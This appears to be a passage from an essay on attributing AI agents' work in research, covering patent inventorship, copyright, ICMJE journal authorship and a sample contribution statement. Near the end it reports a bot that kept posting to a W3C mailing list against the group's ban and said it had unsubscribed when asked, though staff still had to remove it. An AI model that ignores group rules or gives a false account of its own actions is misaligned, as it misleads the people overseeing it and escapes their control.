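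Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) recommends keeping the AI system's inputs and outputs, dated notes and tests, and a record that links each person's technical work to particular claims. The law firm also advises companies to review the list of inventors whenever the claims change, and warns that documentation can't replace conception. The USPTO normally presumes that the named inventors are correct and has no general rule requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI, so these records may go unread until someone challenges the patent.

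If a colleague helped Maria with the design, she must also pass a test for joint inventors. Her contribution to the conception or to making the invention work must be significant, it must matter when measured against the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what was already well known. The test compares people only with each other, so nobody has to calculate whether Maria contributed more than Analyst.

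### Copyright and control over expression

Copyright protects how someone expresses facts or ideas, not the facts or ideas themselves. It therefore doesn't cover the dam hypothesis, whoever had it first, but it may protect the wording of Maria's report.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined "sufficient expressive elements". Maria could meet this standard if, for example, her own text were still recognizable in the output, or if she creatively rearranged or changed what Planner wrote. Prompts alone aren't enough because, as IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office, they don't give users sufficient control with generally available technology. This reason could weaken if later systems follow instructions more exactly, and the Office has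 said it will watch for such changes.

The courts have so far agreed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing his program, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the refusal of his application and that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026. *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that the Court remains free to consider the human-author requirement in a later case.

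An ordinary version history is better evidence here than for patents, because expression is visible on the page. If Planner drafted a paragraph and Maria rewrote it, a reader can compare the two versions. Someone still has to judge whether her changes were creative and whether there were enough of them. Counting the altered words wouldn't settle this, because correcting fifty spellings adds less expression than writing one good sentence.

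### Journal authorship

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that medical journals use. A hydrology journal has its own rules, but the committee's reasoning is useful for any field. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to meet four criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
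2. drafting the work or critically reviewing its content;
3. final approval of the published version;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about it.

Analyst could arguably satisfy the first criterion, and Planner the first half of the second. Neither can satisfy the fourth, because neither can be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The ICMJE excludes chatbots for this reason, which differs from the one in patent law. A record showing that an agent had excellent ideas wouldn't make it able to take that responsibility.

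ICMJE updated its recommendations in January 2026 and added a section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). Authors must disclose their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. They report help with writing in the acknowledgments, and help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. The recommendations include no rule for where to disclose a hypothesis that an AI proposed without being asked. The methods section would suit it best, because readers need to know how the idea arose to evaluate it. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that in some circumstances journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct.

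The patent, copyright and journal rules each make different parts of Maria's record important.

| Rule | Facts in the record that bear on it | What the record can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| US patents | Maria's dated notes; her requests; the time and content of Analyst's proposals | whether she had the complete idea in mind |
| US copyright | drafts, edits and the paragraphs each party wrote | whether her choices were creative enough |
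| journal authorship | her work on the data; her comments; her signed approval and acceptance of accountability | whether the contribution was substantial and the review careful |

### A contribution statement for Maria's paper

Suppose Maria corrects the table and submits a paper. "The author used AI tools" would satisfy few readers, and the full log would be too long to read, so she could publish a short statement that links to the log. The following example statement uses invented details and adds a colleague, Ines Duarte.

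```
Directed     Maria asked Planner (planner-19c2, ResearchAgent 2.0) to
             clean the river-gauge readings on 15 March 2026. She did
             not ask for an explanation of the data.
Carried out  Planner gave the cleaning to Analyst (analyst-7f3a, same
             product). Analyst applied a correction to gauge 7 that
             had no source. This paper does not use that correction.
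Proposed     Analyst was the first in this job to state that an
             upstream dam causes a weekly dip. The gauge file's
             header names the dam. A paper of 2006, cited here,
             makes the same claim.
Checked      Maria compared the table with the sensor files. Ines
             Duarte recalculated gauge 7 with the water agency's
             calibration. Nobody has yet compared the dip with the
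             dam's release schedule.
Wrote        Planner drafted the methods section and Maria revised
             it. Maria wrote the rest.
Answers      Maria approved the final text and answers for all of it.
Records      Log trace-r88, on request from the university.
```

Some of these lines are more reliable than others. The request, the agents' names and the first statement in the job come from the audit records. "Maria compared the table with the sensor files" is her own report, unless the university also logged the comparison. She also has to say which check nobody did, because no log has an entry for it.

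Allen argues in his essay on attribution that a person "directs" an agent only if she can see what it is doing, set limits for it and stop it. If Maria could do all of this during the cleaning, she directed it. The hypothesis was outside her request, so the statement lists it under "proposed". Allen has also designed a machine-readable format with separate fields for the person who takes responsibility, each contributor's role, and the scope and constraints of each delegation. Maria could sign a version of the statement in this format and publish it alongside the text.

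Maria also has to decide how to credit Duarte. If Duarte's recalculation was a substantial contribution to the analysis, the ICMJE says she should have the chance to review the draft, approve it and become an author. If it wasn't, Maria should acknowledge her and get her written permission, because readers may assume that people named in the acknowledgments endorse the findings.

By answering for the paper, Maria agrees to respond to questions and correct errors, but that doesn't make every error her fault. If a defect in ResearchAgent produced the false correction, the university can still seek compensation from the vendor.

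### Refusing agents' contributions

A simpler policy is to refuse contributions from agents. The Credentials Community Group, a W3C forum that develops technology for digital identity, has this rule for its mailing list. In early April 2026, a bot replied to many of the list's discussions despite the rule. According to the minutes, published as W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), the group's chairs had to work with W3C staff to remove it. One member had emailed the bot to ask it to unsubscribe, and it had replied that it had.

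The chairs reaffirmed that agents may not post and that everything people write on the list must be their own. They didn't decide how much members may use language models to help them write. Alkhraishi said such help makes it easier for people who struggle with English as a second language to take part, but could also leave the group with more text than it can read. At the same meeting, two developers presented a system that gives agents identities and records which person delegated each action. Even perfect records of that kind wouldn't reduce the number of messages.

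A ban takes much less work than a contribution statement, and it suits a list meant for discussion between people. Members know they can ask the sender what a message means, and nobody has to read a log to find out who is responsible. But the chairs can enforce the ban only against bots they recognize. If a member copies an agent's argument into an email under her own name, she breaks the rule and the argument's history is lost.

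The same policy would work badly for Maria's paper, because the agents' work is already in the table. A journal that refused all such work would give her a reason to hide where the dam hypothesis came from, and other researchers would then have no reason to check the gauge file's header or look for the 2006 paper. The ICMJE has a better approach for research. It refuses to list agents as authors but still requires people to describe what the agents did. A mailing list could similarly let only people post and ask them to mention any argument that came from an agent.
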